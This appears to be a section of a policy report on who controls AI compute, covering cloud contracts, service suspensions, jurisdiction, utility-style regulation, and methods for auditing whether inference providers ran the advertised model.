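- *The right to run work* determines whose programs the machine may execute.
- *The ability to read memory* gives access to whatever the machine is processing, including a model's weights and users' questions.
- *The ability to stop the work* can mean a command in the control plane or a hand on the power switch.
- *Legal authority* belongs to governments, which can order a company to use its other powers if the site or the company is within their reach.

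The table shows who holds each power in four common arrangements. In the last column, the AI developer rents its machines from a cloud provider.

| Power | Developer owns its data centre | Developer's machines in another company's building | Developer rents a whole cluster | User calls a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Developer | Developer | Provider, or a company it leases from | Provider, or a company it leases from |
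| Possession | Developer | Building's operator, though the developer may lock its cabinets | Provider | Provider |
| Right to run work | Developer | Developer | Developer, within the contract | Developer; the user may only send requests |
| Ability to read memory | Developer | Developer; the operator only by tampering | Developer, and usually the provider | Developer, and usually the provider |
| Ability to stop the work | Developer | Developer; the operator by cutting the power | Developer and provider | Developer and provider; the user can cancel only their own request |
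| Legal authority | Governments over the site and the developer | The same, and those over the operator | The same, and those over the provider | The same as for a rented cluster |

Even the first column simplifies ownership. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, notes that outside investors may own part of a data centre that people think of as one company's, and that the machines may be collateral for a loan. If the developer stops paying, the lender may end up owning them.

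A cloud provider's hypervisor can normally copy and read a virtual machine's memory. Some recent processors and accelerators keep the provider from reading it by encrypting the memory with keys that the hypervisor does not have, but the provider can still switch the machine off.

### A developer with weights but no machines

OpenAI and Anthropic own little besides their model weights, since cloud companies own most of the machines they use. If such a developer rents 10,000 accelerators from a single provider and the provider shuts them off, the developer has nowhere to run its model, even if it kept a copy elsewhere. In a shortage, the developer may wait months for replacements, while the provider can rent the idle accelerators to someone else within days. When accelerators are plentiful, the developer can easily switch providers, and the provider risks having idle machines. Their relative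 bargaining power therefore depends on the market as well as the contract.

The developer also depends on the provider not to copy the weights. Copying them would breach the contract and probably violate trade-secret law, but a court can only punish the theft afterwards and cannot make sure that every copy is deleted.

The developer has less control when a cloud provider sells the model's answers to its own customers, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move the accelerators the provider uses for this to its own research. The size of this business is uncertain, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting the machines Microsoft uses for it would raise OpenAI's total compute by about 25%, and by 50% at most.

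Anthropic and OpenAI have had different arrangements for sales through cloud providers, and their accounts reflect this. According to the documentation, Anthropic counts all the revenue as its own, pays for the compute and gives the cloud provider a share. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. It was more like an author who collects royalties from a publisher, because it owned the model while Microsoft ran the machines and dealt with the customers.

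### Who owns the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, about a quarter of the total, which Epoch AI attributes to the TPUs Google designs. Meta had roughly a tenth.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity the leading AI developers use. It converts each chip to an equivalent number of H100s based on the speed of its 8-bit arithmetic, a method with the same weakness as any fixed conversion factor. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals for December 2025.

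| Developer | Compute used, in millions of H100s | Range | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its parent company |

Together, the five developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of around 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running, so the five used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements or to run smaller companies' models.

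A company can own more machines than a rival rents without having more available for AI research. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but its recommendation systems needed a large part of them. The roles of owner and tenant can also change quickly. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in 2026, now rents capacity to Anthropic and to Google, the largest owner.

A similar group of companies leads in cloud revenue. According to Synergy Research Group's third-quarter figures, reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Their combined share of 61% was almost the same as a year earlier, but Google had gained three points and Amazon had lost three. SpaceX entered the top ten with 3% and Anthropic with 2%. Anthropic's place on the list is odd because it sells answers computed mostly on other providers' machines,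 so some accelerators may earn revenue for two companies in the ranking.

### What the contracts bind each side to

Most large AI contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the machines even when they are idle. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, told investors before its 2025 stock-market listing that customers typically signed for two to five years and paid 15% to 25% in advance. The provider must deliver the agreed machines on time and keep them working. For example, Microsoft's $17.4 billion contract with the cloud company Nebius lets Microsoft cancel any part that Nebius delivers late and cannot replace.

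Many providers also invest in their customers. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of compute from Microsoft. In return, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic would use, up to $10 billion. If both invest the full amount and Anthropic spends it on this contract, their investments will pay for half of the contract, and they will hold shares in Anthropic as well as receiving the revenue.

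Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* lists more of these links. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own shares in Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI, which is acquiring a stake in Nvidia's competitor AMD. OpenAI earns the right to buy AMD shares for a cent each as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises, so AMD is in effect paying OpenAI to be a customer. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is. They also spread losses, because a provider that has invested in its biggest customer would lose both revenue and its investment if that customer failed.

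An AI developer is not necessarily tied to its investor's machines. Microsoft had the first right to supply OpenAI's new compute until October 2025, when it gave up that right but kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI. OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and has since added other suppliers.

Anthropic also rents computing capacity from a competitor, xAI. In 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s that xAI had built for its own models. If the full $15 billion paid for Colossus 1 alone, each H100-equivalent would cost $5.71 an hour. The real price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium.

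Such a contract makes a sudden cut-off expensive for both sides. SpaceX would lose up to $15 billion a year, and Microsoft would reduce the value of its own shares by switching off OpenAI. Smaller customers have no comparable protection.

### Three customers who lost their service

Railway, which hosts other companies' software, spent an eight-figure sum each year with Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, Google suspended Railway's account. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) wrote in Railway's *Incident Report* that an automated action had wrongly suspended it along with many other accounts, and that Google had given no individual warning. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) gives a different version, in which Google had seen a surge of abuse, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had not publicly explained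 the suspension, so it remains unclear whether Google sent a warning that Railway missed.

Google restored access at 22:29 UTC. Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, but it must have started earlier, because their timeline shows alarms from 22:10 and engineers finding the cause at 22:19. Google corrected the mistake in well under an hour, but recovery took much longer. The virtual machines had stopped, the disks came back by 23:54, and traffic did not resume until 01:38. Railway considered the outage over at 06:14.

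The suspension also cut off access to machines that Google did not own. Railway had its own servers and rented others from Amazon, and these kept running. But the list used to route incoming traffic to each program came from software on Google's cloud. Railway's network had stored a copy, which began to expire at 22:35. After that, users could not reach programs that were still working on Railway's own hardware. Railway had title to that hardware, possession of it and the right to run work on it, but still lost its service because it relied on Google for one necessary part.

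Railway's report mentions no compensation from Google. Railway took responsibility for depending on a single provider and promised to remove that dependence. One of its customers, quoted by InfoQ, had already made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

In the second case, the provider withdrew services deliberately. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, citing a breach of its terms, which forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft told the ministry before the public announcement, but the press reports had already given Unit 8200 seven weeks' warning. The Guardian reported that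 the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article. Because the unit could take its work to another provider, it had little need of a formal remedy.

Microsoft wrote that it had not looked at the customer's content and had relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the unit used. It acted only after journalists found evidence that Microsoft did not have. A provider that promises not to read its customers' data can therefore find it hard to enforce rules about how they use that data.

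Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, got only a day's notice. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon Web Services said it would suspend Parler's account the following night. Amazon said Parler had repeatedly failed to remove calls for violence, and cited 98 examples it had reported to Parler over several weeks. Parler sued, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, because the contract also allowed immediate suspension for a breach. Amazon kept Parler's data so that the site could move to a different host, and it came back online after about five weeks.

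The courts therefore gave Parler no quick remedy, and Railway depended on Google's willingness to correct its own error. All three customers used general-purpose computing that other companies also sold. An AI developer that lost tens of thousands of accelerators would find them much harder to replace.

### Whose law applies

When a woman in Lyon sends a question to an AI model running in a German data centre, an American cloud provider may own the machines and an American developer may own the model. France and Germany can inspect and regulate what happens on their territory, but the United States can give orders to both companies.

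In 2013, American investigators demanded emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft replied that an American warrant did not cover data in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Before the Supreme Court could decide the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is.

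Under the act, American officials need a warrant or another legal order to get data held abroad, and the provider can ask a court to cancel the order, for example if it conflicts with foreign law. The act does not require providers to decrypt data for which only the customer has the key. But the European Union's data protection law generally does not recognise a foreign court's order as enforceable without an international agreement, so a provider may have to break one law to obey the other. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent.

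The CLOUD Act covers reading data. To stop a service, governments use other means, especially sanctions. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Microsoft was an American company, but it also did business in Europe. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

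Several companies now sell "sovereign clouds", which are supposed to keep European customers out of foreign governments' reach. They differ in who owns the machines and who writes the software.

| Offer | Where the machines are | Owner | Software | Remaining foreign influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary European region of Amazon, Microsoft or Google | Europe | American company | The same company's | American orders to read or stop |
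| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Germany | German subsidiary of Amazon | Amazon's | American orders to the parent company |
| S3NS | France | Thales, a French company | Mostly Google's | Google could stop sending updates |
| OVHcloud | Europe and elsewhere | French company | Largely its own and open-source | Orders to its subsidiaries abroad |

Amazon's sovereign cloud has its own staff in the European Union, and Amazon designed it to keep running if it lost contact with the rest of the world. The staff could therefore, in practice, refuse an order from the American parent company. Whether they would refuse, and which court's ruling would prevail, is unknown because no such case has arisen. S3NS better protects computations from being read, since Google does not run the machines. Without Google's updates, however, its software would gradually become insecure and out of date.

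A European-owned cloud can still be subject to foreign control. A Canadian court ordered OVHcloud to give police data held on servers in France, Britain and Australia, relying on the company's presence in Canada. A provider can best avoid foreign orders by doing no business abroad, but it would then lose much of the scale that makes a large cloud cheap. Nearly every sovereign cloud that offers AI also uses accelerators designed in the United States, whose export rules can limit future supplies.

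Americans have also begun to consider the problem of foreign control over their own cloud companies. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* proposes capping foreign ownership of these companies, for example at 25%, and requiring their directors to be US citizens.

### A utility's duties

An electricity customer is less exposed than Railway was, although the power company owns all the plant. The customer's protection comes from the duties that the law imposes on a public utility:

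- It has to serve everyone in its area who asks and pays.
- It may not discriminate between similar customers. It traditionally files its prices with the regulator and charges everyone accordingly.
- A regulator reviews those prices.

Utilities can disconnect customers who do not pay, but they generally have to give written warning first, and customers can complain to the regulator. Cloud providers negotiate private discounts, can decline customers, and write their own rules for suspension.

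A regulator that sets a price usually adds up the company's running costs, the yearly loss in value of its plant and a fair return on the money invested, then divides the total by expected sales. This method gives a price of $2.28 an hour for an H100 that lasts four years and $1.87 for one that lasts six, assuming a purchase price of $32,500, running costs of 60 cents an hour, a 10% return on half the purchase price and sales of 75% of the hours. Both prices are below the $2.95 that customers paid in late November 2026.

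That example shows two difficulties. First, nobody knows how long an accelerator will stay useful, whereas a regulator can estimate the life of an electrical transformer fairly well. Second, a lower price would not add any accelerators, but more customers would want them at $2.28 than at $2.95, so the regulator would need another way to decide who gets them.

### How American regulators divided computing from communications

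Mann thought in 1959 that computing might become a regulated monopoly. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies in the United States, decided against this after a long investigation. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) describes how the investigation began in 1966, when companies were selling time-sharing over telephone lines. The FCC asked whether those companies should have the duties of a telephone company, and whether telephone companies should be free to compete with them.

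In its final decision of 1971, the FCC left data processing unregulated because it found many suppliers and no serious barriers to new ones. But AT&T had a near-monopoly on telephone service, and it could have charged its telephone customers more to subsidise a computing business or given competing data processors worse lines. The FCC therefore let telephone companies sell data processing only through separate subsidiaries with their own staff, accounts and computers.

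The investigation had already helped the computing industry. AT&T reduced its minimum charge for a call from three minutes to one, because computers often needed the line only for short bursts.

The FCC had trouble separating communications from data processing. It first went by what the computer did, treating moving a message unchanged as communications and working on its contents as data processing. Many services did both, so the FCC had to judge them one at a time. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon 2003) explains that the second inquiry replaced this test with a distinction between "basic" services, which carried the customer's information, and "enhanced" services, which added something to it, such as processing or stored data. The third inquiry, in the 1980s, kept the distinction but let telephone companies offer enhanced services without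 a separate subsidiary if they gave competitors comparable access to their networks.

By the second test, an AI model's answer is clearly an enhanced service, since the user gets back something different from what she sent. Almost everything else a cloud provider sells also qualifies. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, later regulators treated even internet access as an "information" service, which exempted it from the old duties not to discriminate.

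Both sides of today's debate over regulation cite this history. Oxman, who worked at the FCC, concluded that regulators should not automatically apply old rules to new technologies. Supporters of regulation reply that computing flourished because the FCC restrained the telephone monopoly it depended on. These views are compatible, because in 1971 the FCC regulated the telephone network, which had one supplier, but not rented computing, which had many. AI developers now depend on rented computers as those computing services depended on the telephone network, and the debate is about whether enough companies supply those computers.

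### Proposals for the cloud

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), two American law professors, argue for applying the tools of utility law to the cloud before abuses occur, since antitrust cases take years and deal with one company at a time. Their main proposal is structural separation, which would bar cloud providers from selling AI models or applications that compete with their customers' products. The Hepburn Act of 1906 similarly barred railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway with its own coal mine had a reason to treat other mines badly.

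A weaker alternative would let providers keep their AI businesses but require them to treat outside customers equally and publish uniform prices. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this harder to enforce. A regulator can easily see whether Google owns Gemini, but would have trouble proving that Google gave its own researchers the better accelerators. Narechania and Sitaraman want the rules on access and prices even after a separation, because an independent provider could also refuse customers or overcharge them. In some cases the regulator might set the rates.

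*Why the Cloud Needs Competition* similarly proposes requiring Amazon, Microsoft and Google to give up their cloud businesses, or at least banning practices such as discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount.

The case for these measures depends partly on how concentrated the market is. A standard index sums the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The shares that Haranas reports give about 1,350, and American regulators' 2023 guidelines set the threshold for a highly concentrated market at 1,800. By this index the cloud is less concentrated than its critics suggest, and new companies are still entering. But the figure covers every kind of cloud service worldwide. Very few companies can supply 50,000 connected accelerators, and a customer already tied to one provider has fewer choices than the market shares imply.

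Separation would also affect some of the newest competitors. SpaceX trains its own models and rents machines to Anthropic, so a strict rule would make it choose between the two. Regulators would have to decide whether to protect or restrain Anthropic, which now appears in a list of cloud providers.

### Investment, innovation and dangerous customers

Discourse Magazine objects that new rules would limit the cloud companies' ability to grow and innovate. Narechania and Sitaraman note that the US Supreme Court raised a related worry in a 2004 telephone case, that companies forced to share their infrastructure may have less reason to build it. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, and that spending was already taking up most of the largest providers' operating profits.

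Power companies accept limited profits because their customers can rarely leave, so the companies are likely to recover their costs. Cloud providers have no such assurance, and if a regulator caps their profits in good years but does not cover their losses when a new chip makes the old ones obsolete, they will probably build less. This is a strong argument against setting rates for accelerators, but a weaker one against a rule of equal treatment, which leaves the general level of prices to the market. Its strength against a ban on discounts for long commitments is somewhere in between, because providers use those commitments to borrow money for construction.

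Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the present structure harms innovation among the cloud's customers. A provider can copy a customer's product, bundle its own version with the cloud or charge a competitor more. They cite research on "kill zones", areas where investors avoid start-ups because a dominant company could crush them. They also argue that internet applications grew partly because rules kept them separate from internet carriers.

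The leading AI developers don't seem to have been harmed so far by competing with their cloud providers. Anthropic rents compute from Google and competes with it, yet its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But Anthropic got much of its money and compute from cloud providers, so its success is little evidence about the start-ups a kill zone would affect, which are those no cloud company wanted to back.

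A duty to serve everyone conflicts with the need to refuse dangerous customers. Narechania and Sitaraman allow limited exceptions to open access. They suggest that holding cloud providers liable for what users do could push providers to screen them, though they recognise that such checks could keep newcomers out. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* combines a duty to serve with identity checks on customers. Traditional carriers' duty to serve had similar exceptions. For example, a railway did not have to accept explosives packed like ordinary freight.

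Deciding which customers count as dangerous is harder than agreeing on an exception for them. If providers had to serve every lawful customer, Microsoft might have had to keep supplying Unit 8200, whose work the Israeli government had authorised. Amazon might have had to keep Parler online until a court found that it had broken the law. If providers could instead refuse anyone who violated their terms of service, the duty to serve would barely constrain them, because they write those terms.

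Procedural rules would avoid some of this dispute. Cryptocurrency miners who use stolen accounts can run up large bills within hours, so a provider has to be able to stop them at once. A long-standing customer like Railway could still be entitled to a reason, a human review within minutes and compensation for a mistake. These rights would not have helped Parler much, because it knew the reason and disagreed with it.

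### Public compute

Governments could also supply computing themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option, a government cloud that would compete with private ones and offer affordable machines to researchers and others with different goals. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, names two existing efforts to pool public compute, the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe.

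Both are too small to put competitive pressure on the market. JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest supercomputer, has about 24,000 accelerators, each roughly as fast as an H100. OpenAI was using more than 70 times that computing capacity at the end of 2025. JUPITER can still be very useful to a university that could not otherwise train a sizeable model.

Public ownership does not automatically bring a utility's duties, such as serving everyone who asks. EuroHPC, for example, gives out much of its time through competitions between research proposals. Narechania and Sitaraman also found the American plan unclear about how much computing the government would run itself and how much it would buy from private clouds. If it mainly buys, researchers will depend on the same companies as before, but the government will pay.

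A government that runs the machines has a provider's power to read and stop its users' work, in addition to its legal authority. Researchers who study that government's conduct may therefore prefer a private provider. On machines run by the United States government, however, they would have one protection that Parler lacked, because the First Amendment restricts the government's power to cut people off for their opinions but does not bind Amazon.

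## Auditability: checking a computation on someone else's machine

Without the power company's help, an electricity customer can check what the company delivers. A voltmeter shows whether the voltage is right, and a second electricity meter shows whether the bill is correct.

A customer who rents computing can check the results of some jobs, but not all, without repeating the work. For example, multiplying the factors of a large number to check them takes a tiny fraction of the work of finding them. But an answer from an AI model can look equally good whether it came from the model the customer paid for or from one that costs a tenth as much to run, and the obvious way to check is to repeat the whole calculation.

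The bill is hard to check too, because the seller counts the tokens. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent many models the question "What is today's date?" through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to other companies. The question was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Models split text into tokens differently, but not by a factor of a hundred, so either the developer or OpenRouter had put hidden text in front of the question. With many models, customers are also billed for reasoning they are never shown, so they can't count those tokens themselves.

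### Six claims

People who want to verify a computation may have any of these claims in mind:

- *Which program or model ran.* A provider can save money by using a smaller model, or by quantization, which means storing each weight in fewer bits.
- *On what input.* The seller may add instructions to a question or cut a long document short.
- *Where it ran.* A hospital may have to keep its records in Germany.
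- *How much it computed.* This affects the bill, and some laws apply only to models whose training took more than a certain number of operations.
- *Who could read it.* The data may include medical records or a developer's weights.
- *That nothing else ran.* A developer who has promised not to train a certain model may need to show that its accelerators did only the work it reported.

Evidence for one claim about a computation seldom supports another. For example, a provider could run the right model on the right question, but run it in the wrong country and keep a copy of everything.

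### Logs and certificates

Cloud providers already collect the evidence that is easiest to obtain. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), they record which accelerators a customer used, for how many hours, how the accelerators were connected and how much power they drew. Providers need this information for billing and for catching fraud. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, and an auditor has to trust that the records are accurate.

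Providers can make logs harder to alter without being noticed by including in each entry a hash of the one before. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly change the data and keep the same hash. Someone who edits an old entry therefore has to recalculate the hashes in all the later ones, and a customer who saved a recent hash would notice that it no longer matched. This protects a log against later changes but not against entries that were false from the start.

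Large providers also hire outside auditors to certify their security. The usual results are a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard, and a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes. For the more thorough kind of SOC 2 report, the auditors test whether the provider followed its own rules over several months. For example, they might pick 25 former employees and check that each lost access on time. Auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records, but do not normally watch customers' workloads. The provider pays them and largely decides which services they examine.

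A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence about who can usually enter a building or read a disk, but it provides almost no evidence about which model answered a particular question.

A meter inside the chip would be better evidence of how much a machine computed. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, but Ansari points out that these counters are for debugging and that software with firmware access can reach them. No working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter exists. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get enough into use. Electricity meters can already reveal a large cluster, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation.

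### Comparing answers with a reference model

A customer can also test a service without the provider's cooperation. If the model's weights are public, the customer can run a separate copy and compare its answers with the service's. Models choose tokens partly at random, so the customer has to compare many answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how similar two sets of answers are. Suppose the reference model answers "blue" 90% of the time and "red" 10%, while the service answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%. Two answers from the reference model match 82% of the time, two from the service 58%, and one from each 66%. The difference between the sets is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08, and it would be zero if the distributions were identical. To see whether chance could explain such a difference, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two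 sets many times and measure the difference after each shuffle. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two texts had the same character.

Researchers tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, using 20 to 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services gave answers that deviated from those produced by Meta's weights. Quantization, watermarks or a mistake in the settings could each cause a deviation, so it was not necessarily fraud. But some services' answers were as far from the real model's as those of another developer's model would be.

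*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers do not sell them. The study found 17 such resellers in the code of 187 research papers. It tested eight models from each of three resellers, using a program that identifies a model by its answers to a few carefully chosen questions. Of the 24 services, 11 appeared to be a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched it poorly. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two resellers seemed to answer requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every substitution was a downgrade. In a controlled test, the program wrongly flagged 3% of services that ran the advertised model, so false alarms should account for about one of the 11.

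A model can pass an identity check and still answer badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash from all three resellers passed as the genuine model, but it got only 37% of a set of medical questions right, compared with 84% through Google.

Parikh found far fewer substitutions among ordinary providers in October 2026. He asked for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird" and compared them with the answers 94 models typically give. Forty answers were enough to identify the right model 92.5% of the time. Of 96 services on OpenRouter, 92 matched their advertised model. The whole audit cost $7.20.

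One of the other four was sold as Llama 4 Maverick but appeared to be Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three replies gave the model's name as Gemma 4, and three test messages were billed as 20, 43 and 24 tokens, which matches Gemma 4 exactly, whereas the real Maverick's counts are 15, 40 and 21. The provider insisted that it was running Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. Within a week of Parikh's report, the service had disappeared from OpenRouter. Of the remaining three, one was probably the right model with reasoning switched off, and two are still unexplained.

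The share of suspicious services ranges from 4% to 46% in these studies partly because they tested for different things. Parikh looked for the closest match among 94 models, so a quantized copy would normally pass. When he compared each service with other providers of the same model, 22 of the 96 stood out. *KBF* (2026) tests which facts a model can and cannot recall. This method is also more sensitive to quantization than Parikh's closest-match test, and it distinguished three of five quantized versions of GLM-4.7 from the original.

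### Providers that cheat only sometimes

A provider could use another model for only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the auditor first corrects for the average. Answers from another model should still stand out. The auditor counts the answers whose surprise is more than three standard deviations above normal, and compares the count with a limit based on many honest configurations.

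When a provider replaced 10% of its answers, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Across 26 honest services, it raised a false alarm at most 7% of the time. It failed completely in one case, even with 400 requests, where the substitute was an older release of the same model from the developer's own platform.

After the researchers adjusted two earlier methods to tolerate honest differences in settings, neither method caught any of the 10% substitutions. One was Gao and colleagues' test. In the other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), an auditor ranks the service's answer to each prompt among about 100 answers from the reference model. If the service is running the reference model, every rank is equally likely.

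A provider that recognises the questions in an outside test can also send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. An auditor does not have the weights of a closed model such as Claude, and so can only compare one seller's answers with another's, or this month's with last month's. Such a comparison might have revealed the faults that Anthropic took weeks to find in 2025.

### Why the same question can get two different answers

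An auditor who has the weights can repeat a calculation and compare the results. The comparison is not easy, because AI models often do not produce exactly the same numbers when a calculation is repeated.

Accelerators round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

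The order depends partly on how many requests an accelerator handles in one batch, because the software divides the sums differently for large and small batches. Pooling therefore makes an answer depend slightly on how many other people are using the machine. The type of chip also matters. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of an operation whose result is 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100.

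These differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that may differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, with all deliberate randomness switched off. Special software can prevent this when the hardware stays the same, but an auditor rarely has the same machines as the provider.

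### Running a sample again

The solution is to let the results differ by as much as honest rounding would explain. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, do this with the numbers that a model calculates just before it chooses a token:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider's software picks out the 128 largest of these numbers. Rounding affects large numbers less than small ones.
2. It packs them and their positions into a fingerprint of 258 bytes and stores this with the answer.
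3. The auditor runs the model over the question and the finished answer, and calculates the same numbers.
4. The auditor accepts the answer if the differences stay below fixed limits.

An answer of 2,000 tokens needs about 16 kilobytes of fingerprints. Checking the answer is faster than generating it because the auditor already has the whole text, so the accelerator can process all the tokens together instead of rereading the weights for each one. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

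In Ong and colleagues' tests, the method always detected a different model, prompt or numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues object that its limits are too loose to catch small changes such as quantization. They also describe how a provider could cheat by getting the text from another source, such as a cheap model, running the real model over it once, and sending the fingerprints from that run. The fingerprints would be genuine even though the real model had not generated the text.

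Karvonen and colleagues closed this gap by also checking how the provider chose each token. Many systems add a random number to each candidate's score and take the highest total. If the provider and the auditor start their random number generators from the same seed, they add the same numbers, and only rounding can make their tokens differ. The provider and auditor agreed on more than 98% of tokens. After 300 tokens, the auditor could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. The provider did not have to send any fingerprints. Small changes in settings were harder to detect when honest providers used several types of chip.

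An auditor does not have to check every answer. If a provider cheats on 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the provider answers a million requests a day or a billion. This works only if the provider cannot predict which requests the auditor will pick. *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines this kind of random selection with a check for quantized or substituted models. Sampling is less reassuring for the woman in Lyon, who cares about one answer that the sample probably did not include.

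### Checking that nothing else ran

Rounding can serve as evidence of unreported work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that an auditor with sufficiently detailed records can reproduce a model's output down to the last bit. The auditor does not need the same hardware, because software can imitate the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip. If a provider added unreported requests to a batch, the batch size would change, and the last digits of the output might not match the records.

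Repeating a reported batch could expose hidden work inside it, but not work done at another time of day. To detect that, an auditor would have to account for every hour. If repeating an accelerator's reported jobs for a day took 17 hours, a secret training run might have used the other seven. But accelerators are idle so often that the gap alone would not prove there had been one.

### Cryptographic proof

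A provider can also send a mathematical proof that an answer came from a particular model. The customer can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the provider.

The basic idea resembles ByteDance's method of finding faulty chips, which checks a product of two matrices by adding up the numbers in each row. That method works against accidental errors, but a dishonest provider could add 1 to one number in a row and subtract 1 from the next. In the earlier example, the correct second row was (43, 50), and a false row of (44, 49) has the same sum. The checker can catch this by multiplying the columns by random numbers, say 3 and 5, before adding. The correct row then gives 379 and the false one 377. The provider must commit to its result before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose errors that cancel.

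Proof systems apply this idea to every step of a model. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a kind of hash that prevents it from switching to other weights later. It then runs the model in whole numbers, to avoid disputes over rounding, and commits to the intermediate results. The random numbers come from hashes of these commitments, so the provider can write the proof alone and anyone can check it later. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the checker learns nothing about the weights.

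Producing a proof takes much more work than running the model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proofs need exact arithmetic with large integers, while accelerators are fastest at approximate arithmetic with small numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate result. Proving one step of fine-tuning (adapting a finished model to a new task) for a model with 7 billion weights needed 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which the software had to process layer by layer.

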